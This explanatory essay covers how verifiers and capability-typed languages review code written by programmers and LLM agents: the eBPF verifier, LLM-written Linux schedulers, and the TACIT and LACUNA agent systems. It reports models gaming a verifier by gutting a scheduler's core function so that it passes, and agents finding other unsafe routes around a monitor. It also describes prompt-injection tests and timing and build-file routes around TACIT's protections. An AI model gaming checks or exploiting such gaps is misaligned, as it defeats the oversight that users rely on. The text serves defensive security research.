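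The programmer is the planner and the verifier is the reviewer. The action vocabulary consists of the bytecode instructions and a list of *helper functions*, which are kernel functions that an extension may call, for instance to look up stored data. According to *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025), the verifier is supposed to guarantee that an extension accesses only memory it is allowed to use and treats the data there as the right type. It should also ensure that the extension releases every lock or other resource it acquires, stays within the kernel's small, fixed-size stack, and finishes running.

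### How the verifier checks a program

The kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier*, describes two passes. The first examines which instructions can follow which and rejects programs with unreachable instructions or (in the original design) loops. The second simulates the program from its first instruction along every possible path. It doesn't have the real data, so it records the type and possible values of the contents of each *register*, a slot that holds one 64-bit number.

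The type the verifier assigns to a value determines what the program may do with it. When the program starts, register 1 holds a pointer (a memory address) to the data the kernel has handed over. A copy of that pointer is also a pointer, but the sum of two pointers is a number that the program can't use as an address. A lookup in a stored table returns "pointer or null", where null means the lookup found nothing, and the program must test for null before it follows the pointer. Before reading a network packet, a program must compare its position with the end of the packet. If it checks that 14 bytes are there, the verifier lets it read only those 14.

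For ordinary numbers, the verifier tracks the lowest and highest possible values, and comparisons narrow that range. If the program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the minimum becomes 9 on the branch where the test is true, and the maximum becomes 8 on the other. The verifier also tracks *known bits*, the binary digits whose values are certain. When a program loads one byte into a register, the top 56 bits are known to be 0 and the lower 8 are unknown.

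Each record can hold information that the other lacks. Suppose the program sets the byte's seventh bit to 1, which makes the number at least 64, and then adds 1. The range becomes 65 to 256, but the addition may carry into higher digits, so the known bits allow anything from 0 to 511. However, a range can't express that a number is a multiple of 4, while the known bits can, by recording that the last two bits are 0. The verifier needs this information to check that memory accesses are aligned.

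Twenty independent yes-or-no branches make about a million paths, so following each one to the end would take too long. The verifier therefore *prunes* paths that it doesn't need to check again. For example, if it has shown that the program is safe from some point onward for any index from 0 to 15, and it reaches that point again with an index from 3 to 7, it skips the second check.

The values the verifier records must include every value that can occur when the program runs, but they may include others. A verifier that works correctly therefore never accepts an unsafe program, though it may reject some safe ones.

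### Three indexes into one array

Suppose an extension has an array of 16 one-byte elements, numbered 0 to 15, and reads a byte b from a packet. It computes x by keeping only the last four bits of b, an operation called masking, and then copies x to y.

| Index used | Values that can occur | Values a plain interval analysis allows | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, the masked byte | 0 to 15 | 0 to 15 | Accept |
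| b, the unmasked byte | 0 to 255 | 0 to 255 | Refuse |
| x − y, where y is a copy of x | 0 | −15 to 15 | Refuse |

The first two decisions are right. Masking sets all but the last four bits to 0, so x can't exceed 15, while b can point far beyond the array. The third program is also safe, because it always reads element 0. But the analysis stores separate intervals for x and y and doesn't record that the two are equal, so it can't rule out any difference from −15 to 15.

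A compiler would usually replace x − y with 0 in an example this simple. *Keel* (2026) gives a realistic case, a safe program in which an offset and a size always add up to 800. The verifier doesn't track equations between registers, so it loses this relation, and the separate intervals for the offset and the size allow an access beyond the end of the buffer. If both intervals ran from 0 to 800, for example, they would allow a sum of up to 1,600.

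These programs are safe, so rejecting them limits what programmers can do without making anything safer. A more precise reviewer would accept them under the same safety rule. The programmer can often get around the problem by adding an unnecessary check. For example, masking x − y to four bits would satisfy the verifier, but the programmer has to understand the verifier's weaknesses to think of it.

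### What programmers do to pass

In *Rex*, Jia and colleagues searched the histories of several popular eBPF projects, including the networking tool Cilium, for changes made to get past the verifier. They found 72 such changes, and the original program was safe in every case. The most common change, in 27 cases, was to split a program into smaller ones because it exceeded one of the verifier's size or complexity limits. In 22 cases, developers got the compiler to produce different bytecode, and in 15 they changed the code to help the verifier keep track of values. Nine cases involved bugs in the verifier.

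One of their examples is BMC, an extension that answers requests to the data store Memcached from inside the kernel. It needed only two programs, one for incoming and one for outgoing traffic, but its developers had to split it into seven. They also had to limit how much data it could handle, which is a real loss of function. (The limits have since risen.)

The verifier can reject a program whose source code is correct, because the compiler doesn't follow the verifier's rules. Cilium's source code, for instance, correctly read a pointer to packet data, but the compiler copied the pointer with a 32-bit instruction. The verifier then treated it as an ordinary number and refused to let the program use it to access memory. The developers replaced that line with hand-written assembly so the compiler wouldn't change it.

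The verifier's error messages are of limited help. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) explains that the last line of the log shows the instruction where verification stopped. The program usually lost the necessary information earlier, so the developer has to work backwards through the log to find out what that information was and where it was lost.

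### How the vocabulary grew

When eBPF appeared in 2014, its programs were short and had no loops. Users soon wanted programs that could do more, so kernel developers extended both the set of allowed operations and the verifier. In December 2017, they let programs define their own functions, which took 500 lines of new verifier code. In January 2019, they added a helper for taking locks, and the verifier then had to check that a program holds only one lock at a time and releases it on every path.

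In 2019, the developers also raised the limit on instructions. *SafeBPF* (2024) gives the limits as 4,096 for ordinary users and one million for privileged ones. They allowed loops in the same year, provided the verifier can follow them to their end. The verifier simulates each iteration, and every simulated instruction counts towards the limit. A 100-instruction loop that runs 10,000 times would use up the million unless pruning reduced the number of instructions simulated.

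Other requests were too complicated to express in bytecode, or too hard to verify, so developers met them with helper functions. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (Jia, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) counted 249 helpers in Linux 5.18, released in 2022, and found that developers were adding about 50 every two years. Since 2021, extensions have also been able to call some of the kernel's existing internal functions, which were not written for eBPF.

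### What a helper does behind a permitted call

The verifier checks that a program calls a helper with arguments of the right type and uses the result correctly. It doesn't check the helper itself, which is ordinary kernel code written in C. According to the documentation, any function made available to extensions "needs to be thought through from safety point of view", which leaves that part of the review to people.

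This is easy for some helpers. One that returns the current task's ID numbers calls no other kernel function, but another, which gives extensions access to part of a system call, can reach at least 4,845. Jia and colleagues mapped these calls for every helper and found that more than a third call at least 500 other functions. The real figures are higher because the analysis missed calls made through function pointers.

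They used two helpers to break the verifier's guarantees in programs it had accepted. In one case, they passed a helper a valid pointer to a data structure that contained a null pointer. The verifier checked only the outer pointer, and the helper followed the inner one and crashed the kernel. An attacker could also have used this bug to read kernel memory.

The other case concerned termination. One helper runs a piece of an extension repeatedly, so the verifier doesn't have to simulate every round. Each call ends eventually, but calls can be nested, and two nested loops of a million rounds each run their contents a trillion times. Jia and colleagues ran such a program for 800 seconds, during which it held a lock that the kernel needs for housekeeping. They calculated that a program with more levels of nesting could run for millions of years. It would still terminate, so the problem was partly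 that the verifier checks whether a program ends, not whether it ends soon enough to keep the machine usable.

Both are leaks through permitted actions, and a perfect verifier would not have prevented either. Jia and colleagues also searched the kernel's change logs for security-related fixes from 2021 and 2022. Of the 40 bugs they confirmed, 22 were in the verifier and 18 in helpers. These counts include only bugs that were found and fixed, so we can't infer from them how many remain, but they show that the unverified helpers were about as big a problem as the verifier.

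Helpers can also make two accepted programs unsafe together. *Unsafe kernel extension composition via BPF program nesting* (Chintamaneni, Somaraju and Williams, 2024) points out that the verifier checks each program separately. If one program triggers another through a helper, both use the same kernel stack, and together they can need more space than it has. This is the same problem as the two 60-megawatt loads on one power line, and here no reviewer tracks the programs' combined stack use.

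### Verifier bugs and processors that guess

Bugs in the verifier fall into two groups. Some make it accept an unsafe program, usually because it computes too narrow a range of possible values or fails to check a pointer, and an attacker can then read or change kernel memory. Others let a malicious program attack the verifier while it analyzes that program. Even if the verifier correctly finds the bytecode safe, another part of the kernel still has to translate it into machine instructions, and bugs there can make the resulting code unsafe.

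Processors cause a different kind of leak. To save time, a modern processor predicts which way a branch will go and starts executing instructions before the outcome is known. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces, such as data that is now faster to read. The processor may briefly run instructions on a path that the verifier correctly ruled out for the value in question, and careful timing can reveal what data they accessed. The verifier's model follows one path at a time and doesn't include timing, so it doesn't cover this side channel. Since 2018, the verifier has rejected or altered programs with certain risky patterns. But researchers keep finding new variants, and *Rex* argues that preventing them completely would sacrifice too much speed and compatibility.

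Kernel developers responded by limiting who may load programs. Since October 2021, Linux has by default refused extensions from users without special privileges. According to *Rex*, the developers now assume that "the intent of a BPF program is known", and the safety checks serve to catch mistakes. This is sensible for system administrators, but the verifier no longer does a reviewer's full job of judging plans from an untrusted planner.

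Another response has been to prove parts of the verifier correct. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes Agni, a tool that translates the verifier's C code for tracking values into logical formulas and checks whether the recorded values always include the real ones. Its developers applied it to 16 versions of the kernel. Linux has also included one of their algorithms, for tracking which bits of a value are known, since version 5.14. These proofs cover only the verifier's arithmetic, where a wrong range can expose all of memory. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) notes that nobody has comprehensively checked the whole verifier, which has many features and changes with every release.

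The verifier's arithmetic also still produces contradictions. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) cites a warning from a test version of Linux 6.19, where the verifier's internal checks found invalid bounds for a register. Such a contradiction can be harmless, since it may only mean that the program path can never run, but someone has to check each case.

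### Replace the verifier, or help it

*Kernel extension verification is untenable* argues that the verifier's restrictions burden programmers without providing the promised safety. Because the verifier can handle only simple programs, developers move the difficult parts into helpers, where nobody verifies them. Jia and colleagues conclude that the kernel should allow a more expressive language, so that extensions need fewer helpers. They propose Rust, whose compiler already rules out most memory errors. A trusted compiler would check and sign each extension, and the kernel would only have to check the signature.

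*Rex* puts this into practice. It accepts only programs in a safe subset of Rust, and it replaces several of the verifier's predictions with checks made while the program runs. In the array example, a Rex extension could use x − y as an index without any extra code. The index would be 0, so it would pass the check and the program would continue. If an index were too large, Rex would stop the extension, release any locks it held, and remove it from the kernel. A timer stops extensions that run for too long, so the reviewer no longer has to predict when a loop will end.

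To test the design, Jia and colleagues rewrote BMC in 326 lines of Rust, down from 513 lines of C, and no longer had to split it into seven programs. On eight processor cores, the new version handled 1.98 million requests per second, compared with 1.92 million for the original and 365,000 for Memcached without any extension. Some operations became slower. For example, taking and releasing a lock took 183 nanoseconds, up from 130, because Rex has to record what it would need to clean up. BMC is only one extension, and Rex's own developers rewrote it, so the test shows that a large extension can work well under Rex but not how much the average one would gain.

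Rex also shifts trust from the verifier to the Rust compiler and a library that connects extensions to the kernel. The paper acknowledges that the compiler is larger than the verifier, but argues that a faulty compiler is at least easier to replace than a faulty kernel. The library has 3,500 lines, 360 of which fall outside Rust's safe subset. Like eBPF today, Rex is meant to prevent mistakes, not to stop attackers.

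Rex also keeps helpers, except those that existed only to work around the verifier, such as the loop helper. It wraps the rest so that an extension can pass them only valid arguments, but the C code behind them is still unverified. If the timer goes off while a helper is running, Rex waits for the helper to finish before stopping the extension, because stopping partway could leave the kernel's data inconsistent.

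Other proposals keep the verifier but make it more precise. *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025), a set of changes submitted to the Linux developers, proposes that a program outside the kernel work out a proof when the verifier can't establish a bound. The kernel would then only check the proof. In the array example, the proof would show that y equals x, so the difference is 0. *Keel* adds a formally verified proof checker, and *VEP* (2025) has programmers annotate their code so that a small checker can verify the proof.

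This would remove many of the false rejections without adding the Rust compiler to the trusted base. But it wouldn't make helpers safer, and their lack of safety is the more serious half of the 2023 argument. The best choice probably depends on the program. A short packet filter rarely runs into the verifier's limits and needs few helpers, and the Rex paper recommends leaving such programs to eBPF.

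### Schedulers written by LLM agents

Since version 6.12, Linux has let users replace its *scheduler* with eBPF programs, through a framework called sched_ext. The scheduler decides which task runs on which processor core and for how long. A scheduler that suits a database may be wrong for a machine that compiles software, but few users have the expertise to write their own. If a loaded scheduler malfunctions, for example by leaving tasks stalled, the kernel can remove it and return to its default, EEVDF. This makes errors fairly easy to recover from when users try out LLM-written code in sched_ext.

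In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) first gave the coding agent Claude Code an empty folder and full permissions, and told it to write a simple first-come-first-served scheduler. One of three attempts succeeded. That attempt took 33 minutes, 221 calls to the model and about $6, while they estimate an expert could do the job in five minutes. The resulting scheduler was slower than EEVDF on some workloads. The agent needed full control of the machine and could have crashed it during testing.

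They then built SchedCP, which stands between the agent and the kernel. It supplies measurements of the workload and a library of existing schedulers, and it reviews whatever the agent submits in three stages:

- The kernel's verifier checks memory safety and termination.
- A second program looks for flaws specific to schedulers, such as unfairness.
- The scheduler runs in a small virtual machine, which tests whether it works and how fast it is.

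If the new scheduler passes verification, SchedCP deploys it on a trial basis and reverts to the old one if performance drops. The agent never needs full control of the machine.

With the scheduler the agent chose, the Linux kernel compiled 1.79 times as fast as under EEVDF. On schbench, a standard scheduler test, the agent's first choice did worse than EEVDF, but after three rounds of revision it raised throughput by 60 per cent and improved the 99th-percentile latency (the delay that 99 per cent of requests stay within) by a factor of 2.11. In both tests, the agent selected and configured schedulers that people had written. It also wrote new ones for eight batch jobs, each with 39 short tasks and one long one, and cut their average latency by 20 per cent. Writing a scheduler now took 2.5 minutes and cost $0.45, about a thirteenth of the earlier time and price. Zheng and colleagues call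 the evaluation preliminary. They ran each case three times and don't report how many bad schedulers the second stage caught.

### A safe program that starves other tasks

Suppose a scheduler always runs a web server's tasks before those of a nightly backup. Each decision takes a few instructions and touches only permitted memory, so the verifier accepts the scheduler. If the server always has work, the backup never runs, a failure called *starvation*. The verifier guarantees that the scheduler's code finishes each time the kernel calls it, but it models registers and memory, not the tasks waiting for a turn. The kernel's stall detector may detect a task that gets no processor time, but a backup that gets just enough to avoid triggering it could still take a week.

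Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *MorphSched*, designed their system to guard against this. It has a model, GPT-5.5 in most experiments, write complete schedulers for a particular machine and workload. If the only instruction is to speed up one program, they warn, the model may do so by starving everything else. Each scheduler therefore has to meet two conditions. It must reach a speed target for the main program, and the program running in the background must keep a set share of its former throughput. If B₀ is the background throughput under EEVDF, B the throughput under the new scheduler and ρ the required share, the shortfall is

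max(0, (ρB₀ − B) / B₀).

With ρ at 0.85, a scheduler that cuts background work to 60 per cent of its previous level has a shortfall of 0.25, and MorphSched accepts only schedulers with a shortfall of zero. In one test, the Redis database shared a machine with a background program that kept the processor busy. The accepted scheduler reduced Redis's 99th-percentile latency from 14.1 to 10.9 milliseconds, while the background program kept 89 per cent of its throughput. The scheduler gave Redis a limited boost whenever it woke up, and held back the background program only while Redis was active.

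This repair has the same limits as any other model that a person writes. It measures only the background program named in the test, so a scheduler could still neglect some other task. It also relies on short test runs, whereas the kernel's verifier analyzes every possible run. Zhang and colleagues say that their checks are not a formal proof and that schedulers would need longer stress tests before production use.

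MorphSched beat EEVDF on the main measure in all 120 tested combinations of machine, main program and background load, by 26.5 per cent on average and 87.3 per cent at best. Some schedulers improved the target, 99th-percentile latency, but made average latency worse. Handwritten schedulers sometimes beat MorphSched, as two did when Redis competed with a processor-heavy task. The individual figures deserve some caution, because the reported gain for Redis with that kind of competitor is 23 per cent in one experiment, 36 in another and 47 in a third.

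The kernel's verifier was a smaller obstacle than the performance targets. In 24 selected cases, the model needed 69 attempts. Twelve failed to compile or pass the verifier, 33 passed but missed the performance targets, and 24 succeeded. MorphSched made the task easier by supplying a fixed framework and leaving the model only four files to write.

The failures that did occur show how a planner can adapt to its reviewer. Zhang and colleagues describe models that kept adding redundant checks until the verifier accepted the program. These checks slow down code that runs thousands of times a second. Other models removed the central part of the scheduler because the verifier had rejected it. The result passed, since a program that does less gives the verifier less to reject, but it no longer did its job. MorphSched goes back to an earlier version and tells the model which repairs have already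 failed.

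## LLM agents that must write in a capability-safe language

The eBPF verifier checks what a program does with memory, but an LLM agent that handles a company's documents can do harm without any memory error. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential contract and to send text to the cloud service that runs its language model. Together, these two permitted actions can disclose the contract. An ordinary mistake can cause this, and so can a *prompt injection*, which is text planted in a file or web page to redirect an agent.

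*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that looks for such combinations before anything runs. The agent, as planner, writes short programs in a restricted subset of Scala 3, a general-purpose programming language, instead of calling tools one at a time. A compiler acts as the reviewer and rejects any program that uses a power nobody has granted it. The action vocabulary is the language subset plus a library of functions for files, commands, network connections and calls to other language models.

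### Permissions that show up in types

In most programming languages, code can open any file its user can open by giving the file's name. In an *object-capability* language, code also needs a *capability*, an object that carries the permission. A program can use a capability it has received or pass it to a function, but it can't forge one. Dennis and Van Horn described the idea in 1966, and some operating systems, such as Google's Fuchsia, are built on it.

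A type normally describes what kind of value something is, such as a number or a piece of text. If a function receives an object for writing log messages, the object's type doesn't show whether it also holds a file. With Scala's *capture checking*, the type also lists the capabilities the value can reach, called its *capture set*.

In an example from Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview*, a logger `lg` that writes to the file `out` has the type `Logger^{out}`. A function that takes an integer, logs it with `lg` and returns the next integer has the type `Int ->{lg} Int`. Because `lg` can reach `out`, the compiler treats the function as able to reach `out` too. A program therefore can't hide a capability by putting it inside another object.

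A function from `Int` to `Int` with an empty capture set is *pure*, and its type is written `Int -> Int`. It can compute a result from its input, but it can't print, write to a file or use the network. *Local purity* means that the language can enforce purity in one part of a program while allowing effects in the rest.

Capture sets also limit how long a permission lasts. To use files, a program requests access to a folder. The library creates a capability, passes it to a block of code, and withdraws it when the block ends. A program can't keep the permission by returning a function that reads a file later. The function's type would have to list the file capability, which doesn't exist outside the block, so the compiler rejects the program. In one test run, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from a block and got an error message. Permissions for commands and network hosts work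 the same way. Some limits are enforced only while the program runs. For example, if it requests a file outside its folder, the library stops it.

### Two programs for a secret contract

The user marks certain folders as secret. When a program reads a file from one of them, the library returns the text in a wrapper called `Classified`, which the agent cannot unwrap. The agent can only apply a pure function to the contents, with an operation called `map`, or pass them to a second language model that the user trusts, such as one running on the user's own computer. In both cases the result is wrapped again.

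Suppose the user wants a summary of a secret contract. The agent could write this program, adapted from an example by Odersky and colleagues:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val contract = readClassified("/data/secret/contract.txt")
  val summary = chat("Summarise this contract.", contract)
  writeClassified("/data/secret/summary.txt", summary)
  println(summary)
}
```

The first line requests access to a folder, and the second reads the contract, so `contract` holds wrapped text. The third line sends that text to the trusted model, which returns a wrapped summary. The fourth saves the summary in the secret folder. The last line prints the summary through two channels: the user's terminal shows it in full, while the agent, whose input goes to the cloud, receives only `Classified(****)`. No step needs the unwrapped text, so the compiler accepts the program.

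Another agent might try to produce a crude summary by keeping the first 500 characters, and print the contract along the way:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val contract = readClassified("/data/secret/contract.txt")
  contract.map { text =>
    println(text)
    text.take(500)
  }
}
```

Here `map` requires a function of type `String -> String`. The function passed to it prints, which requires an input-output capability, so its type is `String ->{io} String`. The types don't match, so the compiler rejects the program before it can open the file.

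| Function applied to the contract | Capture set | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Count the characters | Empty | Accept |
| Keep the first 500 characters | Empty | Accept |
| Copy the text to a public file | That file | Refuse |
| Print "done" and nothing else | Printing | Refuse |

The last function is harmless, since it prints the same word whatever the contract contains. The compiler still rejects it because a capture set records what a function can reach, not how the function uses it, which makes this another one-sided bound.

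The wrapper stays on in later requests. If the user then asks how long the summary is, the agent can write a program that counts the characters, and the user sees the number while the agent again sees asterisks. But the agent can't follow an instruction such as "e-mail our lawyer if the contract has a penalty clause", because the function that looks for the clause isn't allowed to send anything, and the code that is allowed to send e-mail can't find out the answer. The e-mail would reveal whether the clause exists, which is a reason to forbid it, but many users would want the lawyer to know. The `Classified` design allows a person with the right capability to unwrap the contents, and Odersky and colleagues leave automatic rules for releasing information to future work.

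### What the guarantee needs

The language has to meet three conditions:

- *Capability safety*: a program can't forge a capability or drop the requirement for one. If it could relabel any value as any type, it could relabel the wrapped contract as plain text.
- *Capability completeness*: every effect that matters for safety requires a capability, unless the system contains it in some other way at run time. If a single print function needed no capability, the rejected program could use that one.
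- *Local purity*: a type can restrict a particular function to certain capabilities, or to none. Otherwise `map` would have no way to exclude a function that prints.

Ordinary Scala fails the first condition because it gives experienced programmers ways to bypass its checks. TACIT therefore uses a subset called *safe mode*. Safe mode bans unchecked type conversions, annotations that switch off checks, and reflection, which lets a program look up its own parts by name while it runs. Programs may use only library functions that are themselves safe.

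No language can rule out every runtime error, such as dividing by zero or running out of memory, so errors need separate treatment. A function could fail on purpose whenever the contract contains a certain word, and the agent would learn from the failure that the word is there. TACIT catches errors and turns them into ordinary values, which can stay wrapped. This makes accidental bugs harder to find. In one set of tests, when a function applied to secret data had a bug, the agent saw no error message and the user got an empty answer, so the agent's instructions told it to return an explanatory text instead of failing.

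The trusted base consists of the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the runtime that executes the compiled program and, if the user has one, the trusted language model. The reusable part of the library has about 1,000 lines, but the compiler is far larger. The trusted model must also retain no text between requests, which the types can't ensure, and the user has to mark the right folders. The cloud model, its programs and everything it reads are outside the trusted base. Odersky and colleagues assume that the cloud model may be cooperating fully with an attacker.

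Researchers have machine-checked proofs that the basic type system behind capture checking is sound, but they don't yet have a machine-checked proof that safe mode provides the intended capability safety and local purity. Scala's developers still class capture checking as experimental, although they consider it quite mature.

The released software also lagged behind the design. According to the documentation for lampepfl's *TACIT*, the version available in March 2026 enforced safe mode with a separate program that searched the agent's code for forbidden patterns. Such a search finds only the patterns that somebody has listed, so a developer who added a database function, for example, also had to add patterns to block direct use of the database driver. The developers planned to switch to the compiler's own safe mode.

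The documentation also advises users to turn off the agent's built-in tools for files, commands and web pages. An agent that keeps them can read a secret file without writing any Scala, so the guarantee would cover only the programs it writes.

Someone still has to decide which permissions to grant. In the published examples, the agent's own program requests access to a specific folder, commands or hosts. ATC, a later coding agent built on TACIT, denies permissions by default and lets the user grant them temporarily or for a session, according to Glama's *TACIT*.

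### Testing the wrapper against attacks

To test the wrapper, Odersky and colleagues built a software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They gave agents 12 legitimate tasks, some of which needed the secrets, such as summarising a confidential incident report. They combined each task with 10 injection attacks, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for secrets, six times under a pretext. They ran each model through all 131 trials twice, once with wrapped secrets and once with plain ones.

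| Share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output | Wrapped | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 120 injection trials | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, 120 injection trials | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5, all 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

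The totals make the unprotected agents look better than they were, because most trials were injections, which both models usually resisted. When the user asked for the secrets, MiniMax disclosed them in 8 of 11 trials and Claude in 2.

The 131 trials without disclosure of a wrapped secret would be modest evidence on their own, since a determined attacker can make far more attempts. The guarantee rests mainly on the type-based argument, which also covers untested programs. The trials test whether the software implements that argument correctly, at least against these attacks. They covered only secrets in the agent's output, so they would have missed a leak through running time.

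The protection didn't stop agents from doing legitimate work. With wrapped secrets, Claude completed 99.2 per cent of the 120 legitimate trials and MiniMax 90.0 per cent, compared with 83.3 and 88.3 per cent without the wrapper. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Claude's lower score without the wrapper is partly an artefact, because it often ran out of turns or time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

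They also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a standard set of injection attacks on agents that handle banking, office work, Slack messages and travel bookings. Across two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, one of about 1,900 attacks succeeded. The attacker had put a recommendation for another hotel into the reviews of the one the user wanted. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in its answer, and AgentDojo counts any mention of the other hotel as a success. Odersky and colleagues argue that this isn't a flaw in the type system, since the policy allows public reviews to reach the user. That is correct, but the attacker's advertisement still reached the user, and a policy about secrets doesn't prevent such text from misleading people.

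It is less clear how much the type checker contributed to this result. The agents were told to keep functions applied to wrapped data "pure when possible", which suggests that the AgentDojo version did not enforce purity for every action. Many injections may have failed only because the planted text stayed inside the wrapper, where the agent never saw it.

The comparison with CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks the origin of data while a program runs, is also mixed. Odersky and colleagues call the share of completed tasks comparable, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9 per cent of the office tasks and 47.6 per cent of the Slack tasks, while CaMeL completed 81.4 and 68.6 per cent. With Gemini the two were closer, except on the travel tasks, where TACIT completed 64.3 per cent and CaMeL 1.4 per cent.

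### Leaks that the types don't cover

Odersky and colleagues exclude timing and termination from the guarantee. A pure function can still reveal one bit about the contract by how long it runs or by never finishing, as a database query can.

Leaking one bit per program is slow for a long contract but fast enough for a password. A password of 20 characters, each chosen at random from 64 symbols, contains 120 bits, so 120 such programs could recover it. Fixed running times, as in Fuzz, would reduce both leaks, with a similar loss of speed.

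External commands are a bigger gap in practice. If a program starts another program, the second one runs outside Scala, and the only protection left is the list of permitted commands. A command that displays a file could return a secret as plain text, for example, so TACIT has a strict mode that blocks such commands. Odersky and colleagues recommend permitting only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical. Their example of a safe command is `sbt`, which builds Scala projects, but `sbt` executes code in the project's build file. Permission to edit that file or to run `sbt` is harmless alone, but an agent with both can execute code that the compiler never checked in safe mode.

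The last gap is in the library. Some useful functions need features that safe mode bans, so programmers can label library code as safe by hand, and the compiler accepts the label without checking it. One example is a function that stores earlier results in a hidden table to avoid recomputing them. This is acceptable if the table holds nothing else and the underlying function always gives the same result for the same input, which the programmer has to verify. The kernel's helper functions also depend on human review. Odersky and colleagues suggest formal proofs for such code, and note that researchers have already proved similar results for Rust.

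### What the restriction costs

To test whether writing Scala made agents less capable, Odersky and colleagues compared agents that wrote it with agents that called tools in the usual way. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and ran each task ten times.

| Model | Airline: tool calls | Airline: Scala | Retail: tool calls | Retail: Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
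| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

The agents that wrote Scala did better in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Odersky and colleagues credit the typed interface, which returns well-structured data, and the compiler's error messages. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison combines the effect of writing programs with the effect of restricting them. Writing programs may help an agent while the restrictions hinder it, and only a test against unrestricted programs could separate the two effects.

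On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bugs from real software projects, MiniMax fixed 41.7 per cent with TACIT and 43.3 per cent without it. The difference is five tasks, which could be chance. Odersky and colleagues think MiniMax probably did worse with TACIT because programming work relies on shell commands, which are awkward to express through TACIT's library.

The models rarely had trouble with the language. On τ²-bench, the share of programs that needed a retry ranged from 0.32 per cent, for gpt-oss-120b on retail tasks, to 7.93 per cent, for DeepSeek on airline tasks. Those programs needed between 1.06 and 1.39 retries on average. Compiling took less than a second, so most of the delay came from the model rewriting the program.

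These results say little about the most capable systems on open-ended work. None of the three models was among the strongest available by autumn 2026, and only one of them attempted SWE-bench Lite. A stronger model might write better Scala, but it might also be better at finding flaws in the compiler or the library. The tasks suit a fixed vocabulary as well. The airline has about a dozen tools, and someone wrote a typed version of each in advance. An agent with a month-long research project would keep needing software that nobody had prepared for it. It would then have to wait for a person to extend the library, or else use external commands and give up the guarantee. (Coding agents, which can choose between fixed tools and a full shell, face this choice all the time.)

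### LACUNA: code written while the program runs

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which came two months after TACIT, gives the model more control over how the agent works. In TACIT, a conventional agent decides when to submit a program. A LACUNA program instead contains gaps, each with a task and a required result type. When the program reaches a gap, a model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks that code as though a programmer had written it there. The new code may contain further gaps, so an agent can divide a task into smaller ones or hand part of it to another model.

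The names available at a gap determine what the new code can do. If none of them gives network access, the code can't use the network, even if a hostile model wrote it. The action vocabulary changes from one gap to the next, so a developer can permit reading in one phase of a task and sending in another.

LACUNA's compiler accepts or rejects the code for a gap as a whole. Suppose a model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number, but it writes one line that subtracts 50 and another that returns a sentence. In a language that finds type errors only at run time, the first line would change the balance before the second failed. LACUNA rejects both lines before either runs, so the balance stays at 100.

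LACUNA also makes the wrapper more flexible. In TACIT, the agent has to write the function it passes to `map` without seeing the secret. In LACUNA, that function can contain a gap, which a trusted local model fills by reading the contract and writing code suited to it. The compiler still requires this code to be pure.

With the extra freedom, agents solved fewer tasks. On τ²-bench with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0 per cent of 392 tasks and an ordinary tool-calling agent solved 90.0 per cent, a difference of about 55 tasks. The paper describes the two as on par, but its figures don't support this. On the shop tasks, LACUNA solved 58.8 per cent and the ordinary agent 80.9 per cent, and the compiler rejected 22.4 per cent of the code. Results also depended heavily on the model. The compiler rejected only 3.2 per cent of the code that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote for the shop, but 89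 per cent of what it wrote for a telephone company. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have seen too little Scala in training.

On AgentDojo, LACUNA completed more user tasks than TACIT in seven of eight combinations of model and domain, but eight attacks succeeded against it, compared with one against TACIT. Zhao and colleagues note that the types don't stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a permission the task needs. The protection therefore depends on how narrowly the developer sets the permissions at each gap. It also depends on safe mode, which prevents the code from using reflection or starting an external program.

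Both sets of results come from the group that built the two systems, at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. A conference accepted the TACIT paper as *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities*, but peer review doesn't replace a test by outsiders who try to break the software.

### Safe operations and bad outcomes

TACIT's reviewer predicts which data and resources a program can reach, but not whether the result will be correct or whether the action is a good idea. For example, the airline's function for cancelling a booking takes a reservation number. The compiler checks only that the agent has supplied a piece of text, so it accepts a program that cancels the wrong customer's flight. The file capability includes deletion, so an agent with permission to tidy a folder can delete everything in it.

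An agent can follow the rules and still fail its task. On τ²-bench, DeepSeek V3.2 with TACIT solved 58.6 per cent of the airline tasks and failed the rest, even though every program that ran had passed the compiler. Retries don't help with these failures because the system asks for a new version only when the compiler rejects the old one.

Blocking individual actions may also improve the outcome of a whole task less than expected. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, review 38 studies and recommend measuring the share of tasks that an agent completes both correctly and safely. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The study didn't test TACIT, and Dantas and colleagues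 caution that nobody has replicated it.

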